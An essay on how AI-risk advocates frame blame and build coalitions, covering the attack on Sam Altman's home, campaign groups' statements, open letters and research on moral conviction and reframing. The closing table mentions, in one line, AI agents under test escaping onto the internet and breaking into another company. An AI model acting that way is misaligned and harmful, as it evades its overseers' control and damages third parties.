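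Fear of catastrophe and blame of a named person are also different possible causes, and Abrams's argument is mainly about fear. Somebody who fears extinction wants AI stopped, but it takes blame to identify a person to attack. According to Znews, the document found on Moreno-Gama had three parts. The first said that he was trying to kill Altman and listed other targets, and the second discussed humanity's "impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman, in case he survived, telling him to treat his survival as a divine sign to "redeem yourself". The document therefore contained both fear and blame, but it does not show which came first.

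A few days before the attack, the *New Yorker* published a long investigation that questioned Altman's trustworthiness, and Altman later admitted that he had at first dismissed a warning that it might put him in danger. Nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama read the article, and it may have appeared too late to have given him the idea for the attack. He had checked into a San Francisco hotel by 6 April, and the judge thought he had planned for a long time. Reporting on a chief executive's honesty is also criticism of conduct, which is very different from publishing a list of people to kill.

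An experiment with four short messages could test whether fear or blame makes people more accepting of harassment, threats and violence. One message would warn that AI may kill everyone, and another would warn only that it will raise electricity bills. The other two would repeat those warnings and add that a named executive is to blame. Participants would then rate how acceptable they found each kind of abuse. Both extinction messages should raise acceptance if fear is the cause, and both messages naming the executive should raise it if blame is. The combination might also be worse than either alone, in which case a campaign could reduce the danger by changing whom it blames, without softening its forecast.

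### When AI becomes a moral issue

People moralise an issue when they treat it as a matter of right and wrong rather than costs and benefits. Psychologists have begun to study whether people moralise AI by asking if evidence about consequences would change their minds about particular uses. Some people said they would not change their minds however much good an application did, or however little harm. An article about the benefits, or one showing that the harms are smaller than people think, would not persuade such a reader.

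Research on other issues suggests how such readers might treat people who disagree. In 2005 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues reported four studies of moral conviction. The more people saw their position on an issue as a moral one, the more distance they wanted from anyone who disagreed, whether as a friend or the owner of a shop they used. In groups with mixed opinions, people with stronger moral convictions also showed less goodwill and found it harder to agree on a procedure for settling the dispute. These effects remained after the researchers allowed for how strongly people held their views.

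If the same is true of attitudes to AI, moral language will make opponents harder to work with, whoever uses it. Andreessen moralised the issue when he called preventable deaths "a form of murder", as did Trump when he wrote of an "Evil Cause" and Coxon when he accused laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Skitka's studies did not measure support for violence, though, which is much more extreme than wanting a different shopkeeper.

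People with extreme political views are often among the best informed about politics, so moral conviction is not a sign of ignorance. Someone who believes that a company is risking other people's lives has a moral complaint, and could not honestly present it as purely technical. But the complaint depends on how large the risk is, so a campaigner who says what evidence would show the risk to be small gives opponents a way to answer the complaint.

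## When should an advocate name an opponent?

An advocate who warns of a danger but holds nobody responsible for it gives readers little idea whom to pressure. Trade unions could strike against an employer, and civil rights campaigners could boycott a bus company. Advanced AI also has identifiable makers, and an advocate who wants them to stop will probably have to name them, even if this offends some readers.

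### What moves people to act

The sociologist William Gamson gave the best-known version of this argument in 1992. In his account, people join a movement when they believe someone has done them an injustice, that they can change things by acting together, and that they belong to a "we" whose interests conflict with those of a "they". He called these the injustice, agency and identity frames. A sense of injustice involves anger, which needs a target. People tend to put up with a hardship they blame on bad luck or "market forces", but may organise if they can see who caused it.

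Research on protest supports part of this. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined existing studies of how well three similar beliefs predict collective action, which included signing a petition, joining a demonstration, supporting a protest, or intending to take part in one. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation with collective action was 0.38 for identifying with a group, 0.35 for a sense of injustice, and 0.34 for believing that the group could succeed. Identity therefore accounts for about a seventh of the variation in collective action. Its correlation was 0.43 when people identified with a movement and 0.34 when they identified only with a disadvantaged group.

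These studies measured identity by asking whether people felt strong ties to their own group, not whether they disliked another. The findings on injustice come closer to Gamson's argument, because a typical question was whether an out-group treated people's own group unfairly. Feelings such as anger correlated with collective action at 0.49, compared with 0.31 for other measures of injustice.

In *Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model of Why People Engage*, Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) repeated the analysis with 403 samples. According to their online supplement, identity correlated at 0.43 with people's intentions but only 0.30 with their behaviour. For injustice, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.25. Only 6 of the 264 results on identity came from studies that could show cause and effect. Feeling part of a movement may make people more likely to attend its protests,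 but attending may also make them feel part of it.

This research is hard to apply to extinction, which threatens everyone and so doesn't give people a distinct group to identify with. The studies' participants belonged to groups with a shared grievance, such as students, nurses, women and immigrants. A campaign about extinction can instead invite people to identify with the campaign itself. PauseAI, for example, encourages its members to hold social events and make friends as well as protest. This builds the kind of attachment that van Zomeren and colleagues measured, and it doesn't require an enemy.

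A better reason to name AI companies is that their interests differ from the public's. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching a system early would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of an accident costing the company $100 billion and everyone else $5 trillion. The expected cost of an accident would be $1 billion for the company and $50 billion for everyone else. Launching early would make financial sense for the company but be very bad for the public, even if everyone who works there is decent.

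The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* argued in 2023 that companies should put safety first out of self-interest, because a disaster would hurt them too. In the example, a disaster would hurt the company, but not enough to change the decision. An advocate who presents everyone as on the same side would leave out the reason the public might need a law.

### Critch's case for less vilification

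In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) argued that people were vilifying OpenAI too much. He had signed the pause letter, published two months earlier, and he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%. But he thought OpenAI had done more good than harm, mainly because its products were useful enough for people to try and flawed enough for them to see the problem. OpenAI had also been unusually open, which gave critics more to attack. He called the vilification "shooting the messenger" and feared that it would lead other companies to say less.

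Critch's other example was Yann LeCun, whose earlier views on AI he remembered as thoughtful. He recalled that many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun between about 2015 and 2020, and held them partly responsible for LeCun's later public statements, which he considered much worse. He worried that the same could happen with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and asked readers to be nice to people they disagreed with.

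Commenters on Critch's post challenged both examples. One pointed out that Critch was harsh about Microsoft and gentle with OpenAI, although Microsoft could release its chatbot only because OpenAI had partnered with it. Another offered a rough guess that OpenAI had brought systems like ChatGPT forward by three to seven years. On that view, OpenAI had worsened the danger it was being praised for warning people about. A third replied that researchers would have wasted much of the extra time, because they could not make progress on controlling AI without language models to study.

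One commenter said that rudeness toward LeCun did not excuse his repeating bad arguments, and another asked for examples of the rudeness, which Critch had not given. LeCun's statements may also have changed for reasons unrelated to how safety advocates treated him.

The most useful reply treated who deserves blame and what to do next as separate questions. The commenter was willing to blame more people than Critch did but agreed with his advice, since rudeness rarely wins anyone over. The commenter had rewritten a recent post twice to make it less hostile but kept the criticism that seemed important.

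Critch's point about openness is a good one, but critics can accept it without sparing OpenAI. They could put the same questions to every company and count a refusal to answer against it, so that secrecy would no longer protect any of them. It also became harder to see OpenAI as just a messenger once its president was helping to fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes much AI regulation. Critch could answer that years of hostility had helped push the company's leaders in that direction, though there is no way to test this.

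### What the campaign groups say about blame

PauseAI tries to criticise what AI companies do without attacking the people who work for them. Its code of conduct tells members to "critique ideas, not people, and assume good faith", and its protesters promise not to make derogatory remarks. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, uses stronger moral language. It accused AI companies of "putting the entire world at risk" in a November 2025 statement, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. But it also said its mission was "to deliver a moral message, never a threat", and that it turned away protest signs with imagery such as blood.

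Stop AI has been more confrontational. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after Elmore threw them out of PauseAI for wanting to break the law in their protests, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Stop AI calls itself non-violent and asks governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Before a sit-in at OpenAI in October 2024, an organiser wrote of "the recklessness of AI corporations" in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Reichstadter, during a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, called on the company's "management, directors and employees" to stop their "reckless actions". His wording blames all of the company's employees as well as the people who run it.

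In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. Stop AI said it had already expelled him for assaulting another member. In a statement reproduced alongside WIRED's report, the group added that it wished "no harm on anyone, including the people developing artificial superintelligence".

After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and explained their contact with the accused, Daniel Moreno-Gama. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to the statement, none explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one that was ambiguous. Stop AI told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum whether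 speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told it would.

The groups' positions on blame changed little that spring, but PauseAI explained its own more fully. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes many people in the industry as feeling trapped in a race they cannot stop, and says the industry should be included in discussions. PauseAI rejects personal attacks because it considers them unethical, regardless of whether they would help its cause. If PauseAI is right, evidence that attacks recruit volunteers would not be a reason to use them. Stop AI kept protesting outside the laboratories, and said its current leaders were committed to nonviolence in both statements and actions.

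Other campaigners showed that a protest can single out one person without insulting him. In March 2026, nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic to ask Amodei to commit publicly to a pause, Futurism reported. An organiser supported the demand by pointing out that the heads of the labs themselves say the risk is real.

Polite language about companies does not satisfy every critic. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence". She objected to the forecast of extinction, which PauseAI would make even if it never mentioned a company. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. He thought dismissing people's concerns about AI could itself feed resentment.

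### Blaming "elites"

In a populist message about AI, a few rich and powerful people are taking risks with everyone else's jobs or lives. This framing is attractive partly because nearly every reader belongs to the "us" and distrust of elites is common in both American parties.

However, the two parties tend to distrust different elites. An attack on "tech billionaires" sounds like Bernie Sanders, while an attack on unelected experts and international regulators sounds like the conservative newsletter Dossier. Many readers will guess from either attack which party the writer supports. Critics can also easily answer the attack on billionaires by pointing out that rich donors fund much of the work on AI safety too.

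If an advocate accepts a link with one party to get a law passed quickly, the other party may repeal the law when it takes power, and by then its voters would have a partisan reason to support repeal. PauseAI gives a similar reason for its rule against partisan politics. It says that people bundle their opinions into left and right, that AI safety is "not that partisan (yet)", and that it wants AI safety to stay that way. Most Democrats and most Republicans want AI regulation to put the public interest first, so an advocate who dismisses either group gives up potential supporters.

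An advocate can reduce this risk by being specific. "OpenAI should not release this model until outside testers have finished" names an opponent, but a Republican and a Democrat can both agree with it. "The billionaires are gambling with your children" makes readers first decide how they feel about billionaires.

### Decisions, motives and kinds of people

Arguments about blame often confuse criticising a decision, alleging a motive and condemning a kind of person. Each needs different evidence.

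The statement "The company released its model before the outside testers had finished" criticises a decision. To support it, a writer needs to show what the company did, who was responsible and what they knew at the time. The Center for AI Safety did some of this in 2023. It noted that days after OpenAI's head of alignment, Jan Leike, warned against a scramble to build language models into everything, the company released plugins that let ChatGPT send emails and make purchases. Anyone can check the two dates, but showing that the plugins were dangerous would take more evidence.

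"The company released it early because its executives cared more about beating a rival than about safety" alleges a motive. The executives' shareholdings would show that they had a reason to hurry, but not that they acted on it. To show that, a writer would need internal messages, testimony from witnesses, or a series of decisions that are hard to explain otherwise. "Reckless", the word Stop AI's organisers favour, partly alleges a motive too, because it implies that somebody knowingly took a serious risk without good reason. Public warnings by the heads of the laboratories help prove that they knew about the risk. But some of them say that less careful companies would take the lead if they stopped, and the accusation depends on whether that is a good reason.

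PauseAI also alleged a motive when it called commentators who used the Altman attack against the movement "opportunistic". That may be true of some of them, but Weiss-Blatt had been writing about these groups long before the attack, which suggests she was sincere.

"People who work at AI companies don't care whether the rest of us live" condemns a whole group. The writer would need evidence about nearly all of its members, but more than 1,000 laboratory employees endorsed slowing down in July 2026. The same objection applies to the claim that people worried about AI are enemies of the United States. Condemning a group is by far the hardest of the three to support, because members who don't fit the description are usually easy to find.

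Its effects can also last. One person who replied to Critch recalled a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky imagined a virus that "cures Borderer culture", meaning the culture of Americans descended from settlers from the Anglo-Scottish borders, and added that he was not saying anyone should try it. According to the commenter, people on right-wing social media were still circulating screenshots years later whenever his name came up, which made it harder to form a broad coalition. This is one person's recollection, but someone from that background might understandably not want to hear about AI from Yudkowsky.

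Critch's post shows that an advocate can ask for empathy and still name an opponent. He wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from training large AI models because of its "reckless deployment" of them. This criticism is mostly about the company's decisions. He also claimed that Microsoft was more likely than most companies to treat future AI systems abusively, but this claim is weaker because he gave no evidence for it.

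### Volunteers or a majority?

Suppose 1,000 people read an article calling for outside testing of AI models. Of these, 200 are already committed to the cause, 500 are undecided and 300 are opposed. One version of the article criticises a company's decision, and the other also condemns the people who work there. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Criticises the decision | Also condemns the people |
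|---|---|---|
| Committed readers who volunteer (of 200) | 10 | 20 |
| Undecided readers who agree (of 500) | 300 | 250 |
| Opposed readers who agree (of 300) | 30 | 30 |
| All readers who agree, including the committed | 530 | 480 |

The harsher version doubles the number of volunteers but loses the majority, so it suits an advocate who needs people for a protest but not one who needs to win a referendum. In February 2026 around 300 people marched past technology companies' offices in London, in what *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. At that size, ten more people would have been noticeable. ControlAI, by contrast, does not hold demonstrations and has concentrated on getting British members of parliament to sign a statement about extinction, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Politicians care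 about what most of their voters think, so ControlAI has more to lose from putting off undecided readers.

Some groups need volunteers now and majority support later. In 2024 Stop AI's press release claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly blocking entrances. The organiser who commented on the release in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* expected a small group only to be a nuisance to OpenAI and attract attention, and thought that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. Those communities would have to include people who were undecided when the sit-ins began.

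The choice also depends on the audience. If the same article went to a campaign's newsletter, with 800 committed readers, 150 undecided and 50 opposed, the harsher version would gain 40 volunteers and lose the agreement of only 15 people. But people forward newsletters, and an undecided reader who sees the harsher version may trust the campaign's milder public articles less.

Volunteers can also win back some of the lost support. In the table, the harsher version gains 10 volunteers and loses 50 people who would have agreed, so the two versions end up with equal support if each volunteer persuades five people, and the harsher version ends up with more if each persuades six. But people who joined because of an attack may repeat it when they talk to others, and so persuade fewer of them.

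Nobody has measured these effects for messages about AI. Research on collective action suggests that people may be more likely to volunteer when they feel angry about an injustice, and research on criticism from outsiders suggests that undecided readers may object when a writer condemns a group. The loss of undecided readers is less certain, because blaming political elites made messages more persuasive in the experiment by Bos and colleagues. If blaming the heads of AI companies worked the same way, an advocate might gain both volunteers and undecided readers, and would only have to make sure that the accusation was true.

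## How have advocates tried to avoid dividing their audience?

Yudkowsky's 1999 plan avoided a public dispute over AI by not involving most people. Advocates who want laws or treaties can't do that because they need support from people who disagree with them on many other issues. They have usually responded by writing statements short enough for those people to sign.

### Short statements and long lists of names

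In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers, executives and philosophers at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed on a list of 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Scott Alexander later cited the meeting on his blog, Slate Star Codex, as evidence that people who worried about the far future and people who worried about biased algorithms were mostly allies. The organisers cared chiefly about superintelligence, but they had invited leading experts on bias and given the subject plenty of time. Alexander was replying to an essay that sorted futurists partly by race, sex and wealth. He thought this made as little sense as treating climate scientists who study flooded cities as enemies of those who study hurricanes.

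The principles covered privacy and autonomous weapons as well as superintelligence, although none mentioned bias by name. Participants recorded that they had no consensus on how capable AI might become and advised against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits". Sceptics and believers could both accept that, but the principles were not binding. In 2023 the pause letter quoted the principle that advanced AI should be managed with proper care, and said that nobody was doing so.

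The pause letter asked for a specific policy, and few people at the leading laboratories signed it. Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that asked for no particular policy. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared that risk with "pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia.

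The sentence was deliberately short, at 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message, as Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. People could sign without agreeing on how AI might cause extinction or what governments should do about it. Hendrycks said that even people in the field believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The names of signatories who were building the technology made the fear harder to dismiss as eccentric. In *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, supporters said they hoped to make the most severe risks easier to discuss openly.

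Meta's leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest danger came from the people who control the technology. MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, a summary from Lazar's research group, adds that the best protection is to work on the better-understood dangers of existing systems. These critics also wanted to avoid extinction, but they disagreed about where the danger came from and what to do about it, subjects Hendrycks had left out of the statement.

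### Left, right and a papal adviser

The Future of Life Institute's statement of 22 October 2025 went further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The institute also sought a wider range of signatories. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later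 counted almost 65,000 signatures.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed in 2023 but did not sign this time. Signing would have meant asking governments to forbid something their companies were trying to build.

Those who did sign described the statement differently. Max Tegmark said that experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence, and Bloomberg used the same word in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called it a moratorium. Stuart Russell said it was neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The wording allows all of these readings. It amounts to a permanent ban for a signatory who thinks scientists will never agree that superintelligence is safe, and to a delay for one who expects agreement in five years.

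Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council, supported the statement and wrote that nobody should present the issue as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists". Tegmark was less careful, claiming that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's own poll had found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, but the other 95% presumably included people who were unsure. The poll's more direct result was that 64%, already a large majority, wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety. A sceptic who notices that the 95% figure is inflated may doubt the 64% figure too.

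### Asking only for the option

"Pacing the Frontier," written by employees of AI companies in July 2026, made a more modest request. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An unofficial copy, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

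Tyler Johnston, whose study of the safety backlash appeared later that year, told Nolan that such "strong consensus" among bitter rivals was a warning. The signatories were strikingly senior, but estimates reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggest that only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed by the first evening. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter.

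Mowshowitz admired the word "pace", which had fewer unwelcome associations than "pause" or "shutdown". It attracted signatories with very different hopes. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed and then promised "my accelerationist followers" to fight any permanent pause. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival required slowing down.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, was glad the letter existed but accused its writers of understating the danger. He suspected that "emerging risks" would make the public think of AI agents hacking companies, while some signatories were thinking of machines replacing humanity. He pointed out that engineers who feared a bridge might collapse would not open a joint statement by praising its effect on commuting. He would have had the letter ask for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control.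 Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but he thought many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop", and he defended the ambiguity as intentional.

Soares has a point under Yudkowsky's old rule that a short version should match the whole story. A reader who supported the letter because of the hacking might feel misled on learning what some signatories feared. They had not hidden those fears, though. Seventy signatories left public comments beside their names, and several of the comments were blunter than the letter. Signing the mild letter also did not stop Jacob Coxon from using stronger language in his resignation posts six weeks later.

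The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected objections to the letter. One economist asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves, and a former Microsoft executive wrote that the signatories "could just stop". Others suspected large companies of trying to shut out small ones. The letter argued that a company that stopped alone would be overtaken, which answers the former executive but does not explain how to persuade China. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

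A joint statement can also come to represent one side. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes several competing proposals that month, including a letter organised by Jensen Huang of Nvidia in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Next Web saw "opposite instincts" in the two letters. OpenAI supported both, and a company can consistently want open models now and the means to slow down later. The two aims would conflict if someone had to slow the development of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

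The word "pace" spread. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Amodei used the word in the title of his September essay, but that did not protect him from the White House.

### A danger to everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to bring every reader onto the same side with the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Anyone" covers both American companies and the Chinese government, and "everyone" includes the builders. If the claim is true, nobody can win the race to superintelligence, so a reader who distrusts China has as much reason to want a treaty as one who doesn't. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, also described the danger as one everyone shares. He gave up jargon and began telling strangers in bars and airports, "I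 think we might all die," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the theory of common in-group identity, which explains why this might work. According to the theory, people who come to see two groups as one will treat former outsiders as favourably as members of their original group. In an experiment published in 1989, Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues had students solve a problem in groups of three and then brought pairs of groups together. They encouraged some students to see all six people as one group, for example by mixing up the seating and giving them a shared name. Others kept their separate seats and names. Students in the merged groups showed less bias, mainly because they thought better of the former outsiders.

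There is some evidence that machines can prompt people to think of themselves as one group. In 2020, Jackson, Castelo and Gray reported six studies, with 3,312 participants, of reactions to robots taking over human work. Reminders of robot workers reduced prejudice against people of other races and religions, apparently because participants thought more about what all humans have in common. But the studies were about jobs, and did not test whether a shared human identity makes people more willing to believe a warning or support a law.

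A wider "us" usually still leaves somebody out. In a British study from 2005, Mark Levine and colleagues had Manchester United supporters answer questions about their team, then arranged for a runner to fall over in front of them. Nearly all of them helped when he wore a United shirt, but only about a third did when he wore a Liverpool shirt or a plain one. When the researchers instead asked other United supporters about being football fans in general, most helped the runner in a Liverpool shirt too, but few helped him in a plain one. Each comparison involved only about ten people, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

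Employees of rival AI companies have found a common identity in much the same way, partly because they shared an opponent. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter calling for limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They described it as a show of "solidarity" against the Department of War, which they accused of trying to divide the companies.

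Shared identity can also distract people from inequality. In experiments that Tamar Saguy and colleagues published in 2009, a more powerful group and a less powerful group discussed what they had in common. Members of the weaker group then expected fairer treatment than the stronger group gave them. Some AI ethics researchers similarly worry that talk of a threat to all humanity distracts from AI's current harms, which fall more heavily on some people than on others. Advocates can reduce this problem by acknowledging unequal harms, such as those from faulty facial recognition, when they say that extinction would affect everyone.

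The "everyone" in the book's title describes a common fate only to readers who believe the danger is real, and some do not. Hank Green, a popular science broadcaster who interviewed one of its authors, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill us, although he took the view seriously. The book also has its own outsiders. One chapter compares AI developers to alchemists, and the book's authors want countries to enforce a halt by military means if necessary, which would make a "them" of any government that refused to stop.

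### Arguing from the audience's own values

Moral reframing fits an argument to the audience's values without asking people to leave their existing groups. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it on environmentalism in 2013. They had found that American environmental messages mostly concerned harm and care, which tend to matter more to liberals than to conservatives, and they suspected that an argument about purity would appeal more to conservatives.

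In one experiment, Americans read one of three texts, assigned at random. The text about harm described the destruction of nature and the need to protect it, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and cracked earth. The text about purity described how contaminated the environment had become and the need to clean it, with pictures of smog over a city, a person drinking filthy water and a forest full of rubbish. The third text was a history of neckties. Everyone then answered questions about the environment.

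Liberals had greener attitudes than conservatives after reading about either neckties or harm. The difference largely disappeared after the text about purity, because conservatives who read it had greener attitudes than other conservatives. The purity text also made participants feel more disgust, which helped to explain the effect. The experiment measured attitudes just after a single reading, so it cannot show how long the change would have lasted or whether it would have survived a rebuttal from a politician the reader trusted.

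People seldom argue this way without prompting. In a later study, Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only 9% appealed to conservative values. Conservatives asked to persuade liberals on a different issue did no better.

Some supporters of the October 2025 statement made arguments that fit the method. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous. Mark Beall called superintelligence without safeguards a possible "ultimate expression of human hubris", a criticism with a long religious history. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the claim that superintelligence threatened national security. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute joined Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, in a project to "shield families"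 from dangerous AI companion apps.

It is hard to tell how much such appeals achieve, because the speaker and the argument change together. A conservative Christian may listen to Moore because of what he says about morality or because he is an evangelical leader. To separate the two, researchers would have to test a religious argument and a secular one on churchgoers, with a pastor and a computer scientist each presenting both.

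Appealing to a value an audience already holds can also set that audience against someone else. An advocate might win over a nationalist by arguing that laboratories must slow down before China steals their models, but that reader may then oppose a treaty with China. The Future of Life Institute uses the name "pro-human" for a coalition it announced in March 2026. The name clearly appeals across party lines, since Bannon and Bernie Sanders both endorsed the coalition's shared declaration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But it creates a similar problem by implying that anyone who opposes the coalition is against humans. A cancer researcher who wants AI developed quickly would have good reason to dispute that.

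The deeper objection is that tailored messages are manipulative, which is similar to Andrew Ng's complaint about message tests. Whether they are depends largely on whether the advocate believes the argument. Janet Oganah, who makes videos about AI under the name JatGPT, mostly discusses work and jobs because her audience knows those subjects, which isn't deceptive. An atheist who tells a congregation that AI offends God is pretending to hold a belief. Advocates can check their messages by asking whether they would be comfortable if each audience read what the others had been told, since somebody is likely to post it online.

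### Joining present and future harms

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that splitting AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones was a mistake, because the two are connected. For example, a method for finding out why a system refused someone a loan might later help engineers check what a much more powerful system is doing. The rules and habits people establish for today's systems are also likely to shape how they handle later ones.

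In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way of cooperating based on the "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Judges can agree that a defendant should win while disagreeing about the underlying principle. Likewise, people who work on AI can support the same policy for different reasons, without having to persuade each other. One researcher may want independent audits because they could reveal racial bias, and another because they could reveal that a model can help make weapons.

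Stix and Maas wanted people to agree on a policy while keeping their separate concerns, whereas the signatories of the extinction statement agreed on a concern but not on a policy. Agreement on a policy is more useful to legislators, since they vote on policies.

Bristow and colleagues offer more practical advice. A government can give different teams responsibility for different risks, so that officials need not choose between them. Researchers can test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the complaint about distraction. Individuals can act as "surprising validators" by publicly agreeing with the other side or criticising their own. Bristow and colleagues give the examples of ethics researchers who admit that some of the excitement about AI is justified, and safety researchers who ask colleagues to stop quoting "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Research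 on criticism from outsiders suggests that safety researchers will take this request better from a colleague than from an outsider.

Some researchers reject any attempt to bridge the AI ethics and AI safety camps, or deny that there is value on both sides. Others would cooperate under certain conditions. According to Bristow and colleagues, some people in AI ethics want the safety side to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real. Safety advocates could concede this without giving up their argument, because a warning that benefits companies can still be true.

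Goodwill may not be enough to prevent division. Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for opposing camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now saw AI safety as something to embrace or resist, while AI's effects on civil rights got too little attention.

### When somebody has to write the bill

Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Altman all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, but they or their companies took different positions on SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against the models causing disasters such as mass casualties. Hinton and Bengio supported it. After the legislature amended it, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Altman's company, OpenAI,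 opposed it and argued for federal rules instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The signatories may have been sincere, since people can agree that a danger deserves priority and still disagree about who should regulate it, what a company must prove and who pays if the company is wrong. Incompletely theorized agreements can also break down when a bill is drafted. People who want audits for bias and people who want audits for weapons can campaign together until the bill has to state what auditors will look for. They might resolve this by requiring both, but only if they agree how to divide the budget.

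Politicians can also cite a vague statement in support of a bill its signatories have never discussed. Soon after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Congressman Ted Lieu linked it to his proposal for an AI kill switch. But a reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes speaks to policymakers found such letters very useful, because officials can point to them to justify acting on a subject they don't understand well. Organisers could get some of that benefit with less risk of misuse by publishing a list of specific measures next to the statement, with the number of signatories who support each.

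### Rewriting a divisive paragraph

The paragraph in the left column below is invented. It argues for compulsory inspection of AI models and would put off many people who might otherwise agree.

| Divisive version | Revised version |
|---|---|
| Tech bros in San Francisco are building something that could kill your kids, and they know it. | Several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and the heads of three of them have signed a warning about the risk of human extinction. |
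| In July their AI got loose and hacked another company. | In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face. |
| The accelerationists don't care, because they're getting rich. | A company that releases a model early keeps the profits, but everyone would share the cost of a disaster. |
| Anyone with a brain can see that these people won't police themselves. | No company should have the final say on whether its own model is safe. |
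| Real Americans never asked for this. | Most Republicans and most Democrats want more regulation of AI. |
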